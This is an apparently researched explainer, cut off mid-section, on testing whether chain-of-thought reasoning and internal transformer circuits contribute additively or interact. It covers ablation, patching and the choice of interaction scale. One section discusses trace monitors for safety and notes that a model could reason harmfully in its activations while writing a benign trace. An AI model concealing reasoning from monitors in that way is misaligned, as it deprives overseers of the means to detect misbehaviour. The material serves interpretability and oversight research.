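# Do Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and Internal Circuits Add or Interact? How to Test It

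## Written reasoning, internal circuits and the ways they can combine

A large language model can answer a question directly or write out its reasoning first. Given 204 + 443, it can output 647 as a direct answer, or it can first write 204 + 400 = 604, then 604 + 40 = 644, then 644 + 3 = 647. The text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In both cases the same neural network produces the answer, and groups of its parts, which researchers call circuits, work together on particular tasks. The written steps and the internal computation may contribute separately to the answer, or the effect of one may depend on the other. The difference matters because people read traces to find out how a model reached its answer.

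The sum and its steps come from *Schrödinger’s CoT*, in which Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave problems of this kind to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They chose three-digit addition because it is moderately difficult. The model may be able to do it without written steps, so we can't assume that it relies on the steps when they are present.

Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put a few solved problems, with the working written out, before the question, and the model continued in the same format. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest models, but on problems that need only one step the gain was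 very small or negative. When the model wrote only a row of dots before answering, or wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored about as well as with ordinary prompting, so for those models the steps had to have content and come before the answer. Wei and colleagues called the written reasoning "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but cautioned that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer.

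### Inside one forward pass

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Most researchers now describe them in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back in. Two sorts of component do the reading and adding:

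- An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each position up to the current one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. After "204 + 443 =", a head might bring over information about the 443.
- An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron.

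After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after the last layer as a sum:

final vector = embedding of the token + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers

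Components add their outputs to the residual stream, but their effects on the answer don't necessarily add. Each component computes its output from what earlier ones left in the stream. If a head in layer 5 is disabled, the neurons in layer 6 receive a different input, so what they add to the stream changes too.

### Four tools for looking inside

Ablation disables a component by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to a value taken from another input. If the model then fails at 204 + 443, the calculation depended on that component. Barez and colleagues report the share of performance lost, which is one minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. A low share is weak evidence that the component was unused, since other components may compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair.

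Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) sets out the usual design in three runs. For the sum, the clean run could have the prompt 204 + 443 and the corrupted run 204 + 143. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the clean run. A common measure is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

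where each term is, say, the probability of 647. With invented figures of 0.9 for the clean run, 0.1 for the corrupted run and 0.5 for the patched one, recovery is 0.4/0.8, or one half. As Barez and colleagues warn, the ratio can go above one or below zero, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations. If a probe finds 647 in the residual stream before the model has written any steps, the information is there, but the probe can't show whether anything later in the network uses it.

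Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations: new state = old state + α × direction, where α sets the strength. The direction is often the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another. If the model's behaviour shifts in the expected way, that is evidence that the direction causally influences the behaviour, but it is poor evidence about the mechanism, because adding one direction can disturb several things at once.

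### One network and two paths to the answer

Circuits produce every token of the trace, so the two are not separate mechanisms. In the example, heads and neurons in one forward pass compute the "604". When the model later writes "644", heads in the new pass can attend to that "604" and bring it to the current position. Ablating a head throughout a run with reasoning may therefore disrupt the writing of the steps, the later reading of them, or a computation that bypasses them.

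Writing out a reasoning trace allows a model to do a longer sequence of computations. In one forward pass, information can travel at most as many steps as the network has layers (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). A longer prompt adds parallel computation but doesn't increase this number of steps. Written tokens lift the limit by linking one pass to the next. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate how much sequential computation can happen between tokens. They break a forward pass into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest version they analysed and 11,662 in the largest. These are upper bounds, so we can infer little from them about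 how much of this capacity a trained model uses, but the architecture clearly doesn't require a model to write out its steps for three-digit addition.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), a small model trained to give direct answers began to struggle with three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. When trained to write out the steps instead, the same model was nearly always right.

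This can be drawn as a small causal graph in which the question affects the answer directly and through the trace. Both paths can be active in the same run, because the model's attention heads can attend to tokens in the question and the trace as it answers. The direct effect is the influence the question still has on the answer when an experimenter holds the trace fixed. There is good evidence for the path through the trace, at least in mathematics, though it doesn't rule out a direct path as well. *KisMATH* (2025) treats the expressions in a trace as mediators between question and answer, and reports strong mediation in all 15 open-weight models tested. Removing those expressions made the models markedly less certain of the answer.

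The path through the trace also carries information in two ways. The written tokens, such as "604", go back into the bottom of the network as input to every later pass. Later attention heads read the internal state at the trace's positions, meaning the vectors that the network computed there.

Internal state only moves up through the layers, because a head in layer 20 reads the output of layer 19 at earlier positions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written token. Internal state can hold more information than a token, though. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it is a vector of 2,560 numbers at each position and layer, while a token is a single choice from the vocabulary. Internal state also depends on the question, since heads at the position of "604"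 can look back at "204 + 443", so the state there could in principle already hold 647.

Observing an ordinary run can't separate the effects of written reasoning from those of internal computation. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded the stored quantities that attention heads read from earlier positions and recomputed them. When the models always chose the top-scoring token, all six tested produced exactly the same text as before. The text determines everything carried from one pass to the next, so the same question followed by the same trace gives the same internal states. Separating the two effects therefore requires an intervention that changes either the written reasoning or the internal computation while holding the other fixed.

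In an intervention of this kind, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*) patched the internal state at a single token of a trace into a direct-answer run on the same question. The patched run could give the right answer even when the trace had ended in a wrong one. The run contained none of the trace's words, so the state must have carried something useful. How much it carries in normal use is less clear, because the patch puts the state at the end of a prompt where it would never ordinarily occur.

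Experiments in which models write rows of dots instead of reasoning bear on the same point. The model has an internal state at each dot, but the written dots are the same whatever the problem. They did not help the models tested by Wei and colleagues. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, cites later experiments in which models solved complex tasks after writing only filler. Any such gain has to come through the internal state, so the balance between the written text and the internal state probably varies with the model and its training.

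### Three senses of "compose"

"Compose" can mean that circuits and written reasoning work in series, in parallel or by modulation. Detecting each would require different experiments.

**In series**, a circuit carries out each written step and takes the previous step as its input. The clearest early example is *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024), which trained toy transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on tasks that proceed item by item. One task was parity, which is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The network read the whole string and an end-of-input marker, then wrote the running parity up to each item in turn, using 1 for odd and 0 for even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct trace is 1, 1, 0, 1.

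Suppose the network has written 1, 1, 0 and must produce the fourth result. The first-layer head attends to the end-of-input marker and retrieves its position. The first MLP layer helps subtract that position from the current one to determine that this is step four. The second-layer head then fetches the fourth input item, a 1. The last result, a 0, is already in the residual stream because it is the token at the current position. The second MLP layer combines the 0 and the 1 into a new result, 1, which the network writes down and reads on the next pass. Cabannes and colleagues named this pattern an iteration head.

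They tested this account by intervening on the network as well as inspecting it. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced the heads to attend exactly as the account predicts, but performance fell close to random when they removed the focus of either head. They also took a network trained only to copy its input and retrained only its second MLP layer on parity. This changed the rule applied at each step but not the fetching mechanism, and the network reached 100% accuracy.

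Even on a task as simple as parity, the same correct trace can come from different circuits. A toy transformer with a single layer, too shallow for an iteration head, also learned to write correct parity traces. In one small configuration, direct answers were more accurate than written steps, because adding up all the bits at once was easier for the network than keeping track of positions. Later work on trained language models also points towards computation in series. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied multi-step arithmetic and reached the conclusion in their title, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*.

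**In parallel**, a direct path and a trace path both contribute to the answer. For 204 + 443, the network could add the two numbers from the question while other heads copy 647 from the end of the trace. Kang and colleagues found something like this when they altered a sum that the model only had to copy into its closing sentence. The model copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original sum the other half. Pan and colleagues describe a similar split in a Llama-2 model. It worked on the answer directly from the question while also following the steps, and the two computations met in later layers.

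Parallel paths need not have additive effects. If either path alone is enough to produce 647, cutting one changes nothing while the other is intact, but cutting both loses the answer. The effect of cutting one path then depends on whether the other is intact, which is what interaction means.

In **modulation**, the trace changes which components are active or what they attend to. The written steps might then matter even if they contain no number that the answer needs, because they put the network into a different mode of working. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features, patterns of activation that ideally each stand for one thing, from models solving GSM8K problems with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Moving a small set of features from the chain-of-thought runs into the runs without it raised the score of the answer. This fits modulation,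 though the transplanted features might equally have carried intermediate results. Kang and colleagues report a more specific sign of modulation. They altered a written step and held the model's attention to the pattern it shows in unaltered runs. The model then followed the altered number more often than when its attention was free to shift, so the error had apparently made the freely attending network rely less on the text.

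### What depends on the answer

A person who reads the trace for 204 + 443 and finds no mistakes knows that the written arithmetic is correct. If the model works in series, the reader has also more or less checked the computation, and a mistake in the trace would explain a mistake in the answer. If a direct path determined the answer, the trace could be correct without having affected it. A trace's faithfulness is the extent to which it describes the computation behind the answer, though researchers define the term in competing ways.

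Safety work already relies on traces. Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies and research institutes, recommend monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's trace and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Their case is strongest for tasks that need more serial computation than a forward pass allows, because some of the reasoning then has to go through the text. They caution that other relevant reasoning may not appear in the text even then. On tasks that a model could do internally, harmful reasoning may take place in the activations while the trace looks benign.

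Modulation makes it harder to test a model's reliance on its written reasoning by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If the edit itself makes the network rely less on the text, an unchanged answer shows how the model treats edited reasoning, but the model may still have depended on the original.

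## What it means for two causes to add or to interact

To test whether written reasoning and a component add or interact, an experimenter needs four conditions. The model answers the same questions with a reasoning trace and without one, each time once with the component intact and once with it disabled. Let Y be the outcome, for now the share of correct answers. The interaction is then

I = [Y(trace, intact) − Y(trace, disabled)] − [Y(direct, intact) − Y(direct, disabled)]

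The first bracket is how much disabling the component lowers performance when the model writes a reasoning trace, and the second is how much it lowers performance when the model answers directly. I is positive if the component matters more when there is a trace and negative if it matters less, as might happen if the written steps can do the component's work. If I is zero, disabling the component lowers performance by the same amount with or without a trace, and the two causes are additive. Rearranging the terms shows that I also equals the benefit of the trace with the component intact minus its benefit with the component disabled, so the value of I doesn't show which cause modifies the other.

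Epidemiologists use the same contrast for pairs of exposures such as smoking and asbestos. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, call a positive value super-additive and a negative one sub-additive. The meaning of the sign and the scale of the contrast vary between papers. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with different combinations of five published improvements and measured their loss. Because lower loss is better, a positive interaction means that two improvements together helped less than the sum of their separate gains. Sengupta's contrast is also half the size of I, so a value of 0.012 means that adding one improvement changes the benefit of the other by about 0.024.

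The experimenter also has to decide when to disable the component in a run with a trace. If the component is off from the first token of the trace, the model may write different steps, and the interaction term I includes any damage to the trace. If the experimenter supplies a trace that the intact model wrote and disables the component only for the final answer, I excludes that damage. In the examples below, the component is off for the whole run.

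### The same four accuracies on different scales

Suppose that disabling a component lowers direct accuracy from 60% to 40% and trace accuracy from 90% to 70%. Both fall by 20 points, so the effects are additive in accuracy. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), direct accuracy falls by 0.81 (from 0.405 to −0.405) and trace accuracy by 1.35 (from 2.20 to 0.85). The interaction, which is the trace drop minus the direct drop, is therefore +0.54 in log-odds. If the log-odds had fallen equally, trace accuracy would have dropped only to 80%, and the interaction would have been −10 points in accuracy.

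Ratios give two more answers, one for successes and one for errors. Given a fall in direct accuracy from 60% to 40%, the table shows what "the same effect" would do to a trace accuracy of 90%.

| Effect of losing the component, if equal in both modes | Trace accuracy it would leave | Sign of I if trace accuracy is really 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Takes away 20 points | 70% | zero |
| Takes away 0.81 in log-odds | 80% | positive |
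| Leaves two thirds of the correct answers | 60% | negative |
| Multiplies the errors by 1.5 | 85% | positive |

This happens with real data too. VanderWeele and Knol cite a lung cancer study in which the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The interaction is positive on the difference scale, at about three percentage points, but negative on the ratio scale, because the joint exposure multiplied the baseline risk by 41, while the two separate ratios multiply to nearly 53. When both causes have some effect, the absence of an interaction on one of these scales implies an interaction on the other. Readers who aren't told the scale of a reported interaction therefore learn little more than that both causes have some effect.

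Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the underlying argument for psychology. Experimenters measure the probability of a response to learn about some quantity behind it, so their conclusions depend on how the probability maps onto that quantity. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100 km drive. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14, so equal increases in speed save different amounts of time. They call an interaction removable if rescaling the outcomes can eliminate it without changing their order.

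Rescaling cannot remove a crossover interaction, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot turn a loss into a gain. For example, losing a component might lower direct accuracy from 60% to 40% but raise trace accuracy from 70% to 80%, perhaps because the component had been making the model return to its first guess. Clear cases seem to be rare, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues classed only four of 66 interactions in the 2008 issues of one journal as nonremovable. As a quick check, an interaction I crosses over only if half of I is larger, ignoring signs, than the average effect of the trace or the average effect of the component. This fits the claim in the subtitle of *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis, out of the two average effects and the interaction, is always uninterpretable.

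### When a trace uses the component several times

A model may use a component once for a direct answer and many times while writing a trace. If losing the component cuts the success rate of one step from 98% to 90%, a direct answer that needs one such step loses 8 points. A trace that needs five correct steps falls from 0.98⁵ = 0.904 to 0.90⁵ = 0.590, a loss of about 31 points. The interaction I is therefore about +23 points, even though the component performs the same function at every step.

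So repeated use supplies a third baseline, alongside equal drops in points and equal drops in log-odds. If one step succeeds with probability p when the component is intact and q when it is disabled, the success rate of a trace of n steps should fall by pⁿ − qⁿ. Only a different drop suggests that the trace changes what the component does. This baseline is still needed when drops are measured in log-odds. At five steps the drops are close, 1.69 for the direct answer and 1.88 for the trace, but at twenty steps the trace's drop is 2.67.

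*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads had a particularly strong effect when the model reasoned in writing, and some effect when it answered directly. Repeated use of those heads during written reasoning could by itself produce this pattern.

The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from these assumptions and then shows how models depart from them. The models they tested kept a running total of numbers looked up in a dictionary, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. The more wrong totals the experimenters planted in the history, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Disabling a component could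 therefore lower accuracy by more than pⁿ − qⁿ just because early mistakes lead to later ones. Recent models that reason before answering did not show this sensitivity to their own mistakes.

Results for AI agents on long tasks depart from the baseline in both directions. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the baseline predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* interprets this as a sign that agents persist in their errors. However, the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts a fall to 34%. Some of that gap may come from averaging. If one-step accuracy is 100% on half of all questions and 80% on the other half, the average is 90%, which predicts a five-step success rate of 59%, but the actual rate is 66%.

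A trace can also use a component repeatedly in a way that reduces the harm from losing it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ, where a is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a model works out a sum twice and can recognise the right result, the fall from 98% to 90% per attempt lowers overall success from 99.96% to 99%. Accuracy then drops by about one point with the trace and eight points with a direct answer, so I is about −7. Repair has a similar effect, since a model that notices a wrong intermediate result can still reach the right answer. The experimenter therefore has to check how often actual traces use the component, and whether later steps check earlier ones, before choosing a baseline.

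### Floors and ceilings

If direct accuracy is only 3%, disabling a component can lower it by at most 3 points. A fall in trace accuracy from 90% to 70% then makes I at least +17, whatever the component does for direct answers. This floor is especially likely to mislead here because the tasks on which written reasoning helps most are often ones the model can hardly do without it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the practical floor is 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

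The bias tends to reverse at the ceiling. If the trace brings the model's probability of the right answer close to 1, removing the component may lower that probability without changing the answer. In that case, I is negative even though the component still contributes.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found both problems in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The model got 0.0% of simple additions right, so disabling an attention head could not lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the items right in a copying task, where it had to finish the repetition of a four-word sequence, and disabling a head could lower its confidence without changing the word it chose. The log-probability of the correct answer remained informative in both tasks. On the copying task, disabling one of five heads that Huang had selected on other examples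 lowered this log-probability by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.03 for heads picked at random.

In runs with a trace, once the trace ends in "= 647", the probability of answering 647 mostly reflects copying from the text. Damage to the earlier reasoning shows up in which traces the model writes, so the experimenter has to let the disabled model write many traces of its own and average over the results. Log-odds don't help when a score is exactly 0% or 100%, because they are infinite there.

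Choosing questions of medium difficulty helps avoid floors and ceilings, but Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that these are only one form of the scale problem. In the first example, the sign of I depended on the scale even though none of the accuracies (60%, 40%, 90% and 70%) was at an extreme.

### Redundancy, joint necessity and override

If the trace and the component are redundant, either one is enough for a correct answer, so accuracy is high in three of the four conditions and I is negative. If both are necessary, accuracy is high only in the condition that has both, and I is positive.

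Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, applied the same logic to pairs of connections inside GPT-2 small. Removing one connection made little difference to the model's output when they had classed the connections as redundant. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two when they had classed them as jointly necessary, but much less when they had classed them as additive. An experimenter who disables a component only in runs with a trace can therefore miss a redundant one, because its contribution becomes visible when the trace is also absent.

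In override, the trace and the internal computation lead to different answers, and one of them determines the model's output. The four conditions can't reveal override because none of them sets up such a conflict. If the trace always overrides the internal computation, disabling the component might lower direct accuracy from 60% to 40% and leave trace accuracy at 90%, but redundancy would produce the same figures. Claiming that trace accuracy stayed the same also requires positive evidence. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions borderline, because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none, especially near a floor or ceiling.

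To separate override from redundancy, the experimenter can edit the trace for 204 + 443 so that it ends with the wrong answer, 657. If the trace overrides the internal computation, the model answers 657 whether or not the component is intact. If the internal computation overrides the trace and depends on the component, the model answers 647 only while the component is intact. The experimenter has to record which answer the model gave, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish following the trace from other mistakes.

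*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the half of such a test that changes the reasoning text. The experimenters inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and measured how often an expected item still appeared in the response, with 100 samples for each of 50 queries. A large drop shows that the text influenced the output. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the output matched the altered sum only about half the time.

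An average can hide a mixture of these patterns. Suppose each question has a fixed outcome in each condition. Both sets of questions below give the accuracies from the first example, where I is zero.

| The model is right | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| in all four conditions | 40% | 40% |
| whenever there is a trace | 30% | 10% |
| whenever the component is intact | 20% | 0% |
| if it has either one (redundancy) | 0% | 20% |
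| only if it has both (joint necessity) | 0% | 20% |
| never | 10% | 10% |

The two causes interact on none of the questions in set A and on 40% of those in set B, where the two kinds of interaction cancel out.

If neither the trace nor the component ever turns a right answer into a wrong one, I in accuracy equals the share of questions that need both minus the share for which either is enough. When I is positive, at least that share of questions need both. VanderWeele and Knol give this bound for exposures and disease, but they call the assumption behind it strong. It is doubtful for language models, since Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy on one-step problems. Without the assumption, the lower bound is Y(trace, intact) − Y(trace, disabled) − Y(direct, intact). In the example, this is 90 − 70 − 60 = −40, which doesn't show that any questions need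 both.

An experimenter can have a model answer the same question in all four conditions, then count the patterns of right and wrong answers question by question instead of inferring them from averages. Epidemiologists can't do this because each person has either smoked or not. If the model samples its answers, each question needs repeated runs to estimate the probability of success in each condition.

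### Which scale suits which question

Accuracy is the right scale for measuring how many more questions a model will get wrong after a change. A developer who wants to remove a component to make a model cheaper to run needs to know that number, both with written reasoning and without. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about medicine. A drug might raise the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. It multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second.

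Log-odds on individual questions are a better justified scale for studying how contributions combine inside a single forward pass. When a model chooses between two answers, the log-odds between them equal the difference between their logits. The network computes these logits from the residual stream, where its components' outputs add up. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sums the contributions of attention heads on this scale, but cautions that the final normalisation and interactions further along the network can be nonlinear. This justification doesn't extend to the log-odds of an average accuracy, because averaging accuracy over easy and hard questions before converting to log-odds gives a different number from averaging the log-odds of each question.

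Ratios of success are a suitable measure when independent stages must all go right. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease with two stages, where one factor doubles the chance of the first stage and another makes the second five times as likely. Neither factor changes the other's effect, but together they raise the risk tenfold, so the additive contrast is positive. If a component helps the model understand the question and the trace helps with the calculation that follows, multiplication is likewise the natural baseline. If either of two routes can deliver the answer and they fail independently, their error rates multiply instead. If the component is used within individual steps of the trace, the baseline should be the one for repeated use.

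Researchers often test for interactions on whichever scale their analysis already uses. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested 1,536 combinations of prompting choices and model properties and counted each factor's significant interactions as a sign of how volatile it was. They measured interactions in accuracy, and the counts might well have been different in log-odds. Publishing the accuracy in all four conditions lets readers redo the calculation on another scale. An interaction that keeps its sign under every baseline that is plausible for the task is much better evidence than one that appears only in percentage points, though detecting it generally takes a large sample.

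## How components combine within a single forward pass

Components can interact even when the model writes no reasoning. This affects any comparison between a component's effect on direct answers and its effect in runs with a reasoning trace, because both may depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Arithmetic is a good first example because researchers have studied it at the level of individual neurons.

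### Many small contributions to one answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so it produces the full answer, 158, in one forward pass.

They patched single attention heads and MLP layers with activations from an unrelated problem and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards that problem's answer. Very few attention heads mattered. Each copied information about an operand or the operator to the final position, where middle and late MLP layers produced the answer. They could accurately decode the answer with probes only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When they replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages,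 the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer.

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for one type of arithmetic problem. Plotting these neurons' activations against the two operands showed that many respond to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first operand is even. When the answer to a subtraction is 158, each matching neuron raises the logit of 158 only slightly, but the increases add up until 158 has the highest score.

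Two ablation experiments tested this account. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one type, such as those for even first operands. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and fell less on other problems. In the second, they disabled neurons from all the types that should apply to each problem. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from types that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, disabling 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

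We would expect the partial loss in the first experiment and the near-total loss in the second if contributions add up and the model then picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 2 logits and six neurons each contribute 0.5 to its lead. Disabling three of them leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays the same, but disabling five puts the runner-up ahead. The neurons look redundant when judged by accuracy, even though their effects on the logits are additive.

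The model's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 solved with 50 that it failed. The failed problems had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons together contributed slightly less to the logit of the right answer.

The neurons' contributions to the residual stream are additive within one MLP layer, but these results don't establish that the neurons are additive throughout the network. Neurons in the same layer all receive the same input and not each other's outputs, so disabling one removes its vector and leaves the others unchanged. But some heuristic neurons respond to a single operand and write features that later layers process further, so disabling one of them also changes the activations of later neurons. The ablations removed neurons in groups, so they don't show how much the effect of one neuron depends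 on another.

### Separate digits and different formats

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues argue that the mechanism is more orderly than a collection of heuristics. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), they looked for groups of neurons, with each group producing one digit of the answer. They scored every neuron by how well its activation distinguished among the possible sub-problems at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and grouped the high-scoring neurons into a circuit for that position.

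They then swapped activations between two sums. In one example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activations of the units circuit with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with the hundreds and tens from the first sum and the units from the second. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, such swaps produced exactly the intended mix of digits in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates ranged from 15% to 33.5%.

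If the digits were fully independent, a swap would move probability only from the original answer to the intended one. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units circuit in the smaller model, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability and the intended answer gained 31. Another 11 points went to the answer with both units and tens changed, and about 30 went to numbers that didn't combine the digits of the two answers. About 60% of the neurons in each layer of that model belonged to one of the circuits, so a swap also replaces much of what the layer computes.

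The choice of problems also favours a finding of independence. None of the sums in the main experiments involved a carry, which is how the result at one position affects the next. Baeumel and colleagues report that the same mechanisms operate in sums with carries, but the swap rates above come from sums in which each digit could be computed separately.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether neurons keep their role when the surrounding text changes. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, ranked the neurons separately for each format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. When they replaced the other late MLP neurons with averages, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact, the models retained nearly all their performance on addition and subtraction. Disabling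 only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while disabling an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

They also picked calculations that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than separate circuits. That seems right, but the copied activations already encode the right answer, so the original fault could lie earlier, for instance in attention heads that moved poor information about the operands.

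The shared neurons often played somewhat different roles in different formats. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of them fell into exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, though the sets overlapped substantially. A written step such as "604 + 40 = 644" is another format for a calculation, and the same neurons may well compute it. If so, disabling them would harm both direct answers and written steps, but Naganna and colleagues didn't test chain-of-thought traces.

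### How a component depends on the rest of the network

Activation patching can either restore a component's clean activation in a corrupted run or put its corrupted activation into a clean run. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that these two procedures measure different quantities, and that the difference is an interaction.

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the component. Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt when M has its activation from the corrupted one. The two effects are

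PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the gain from restoring the component while everything else stays corrupted. NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the loss from corrupting the component while everything else stays clean. Subtracting the first from the second gives

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

so NIE = PIE + INT. This is the two-by-two contrast again. One factor is the state of the component, and the other is the state of everything that reaches the later layers without passing through it. In a transformer there is always such a bypass, because each component adds to a residual stream that also carries the work of the others.

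In the invented example used earlier to explain recovery, the probability of the right answer was 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the corrupted run with one component restored, so PIE is 0.4. Suppose that corrupting the same component in the clean run lowers the probability only to 0.8. NIE is then 0.1 and INT is −0.3. The component has a large effect when the rest of the network is corrupted but a small one when the rest is clean.

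The size of INT depends on how the later layers respond to changes in the residual stream. Let z be the stream's vector in the corrupted run, just after the component has written to it, and let Ψ turn that vector into the final output. Switching the component to its clean activation moves the vector by δ_M, and switching everything else moves it by δ_B. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram:

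INT = Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_B) + Ψ(z)

If Ψ is a linear function plus a constant, all the terms cancel. If it curves, a remainder is left. Integrating once along each side of the parallelogram shows that this remainder is the average second derivative of Ψ in the two directions, which gives the bound

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

For example, in one dimension, if Ψ(z) = z², z = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2, then INT = 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. This equals the product of the two changes and the second derivative of Ψ, 1 × 2 × 2.

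The bound explains why the two directions of patching agree in some studies and not in others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads by NIE and by PIE and measured the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 small on a grammar task whose clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

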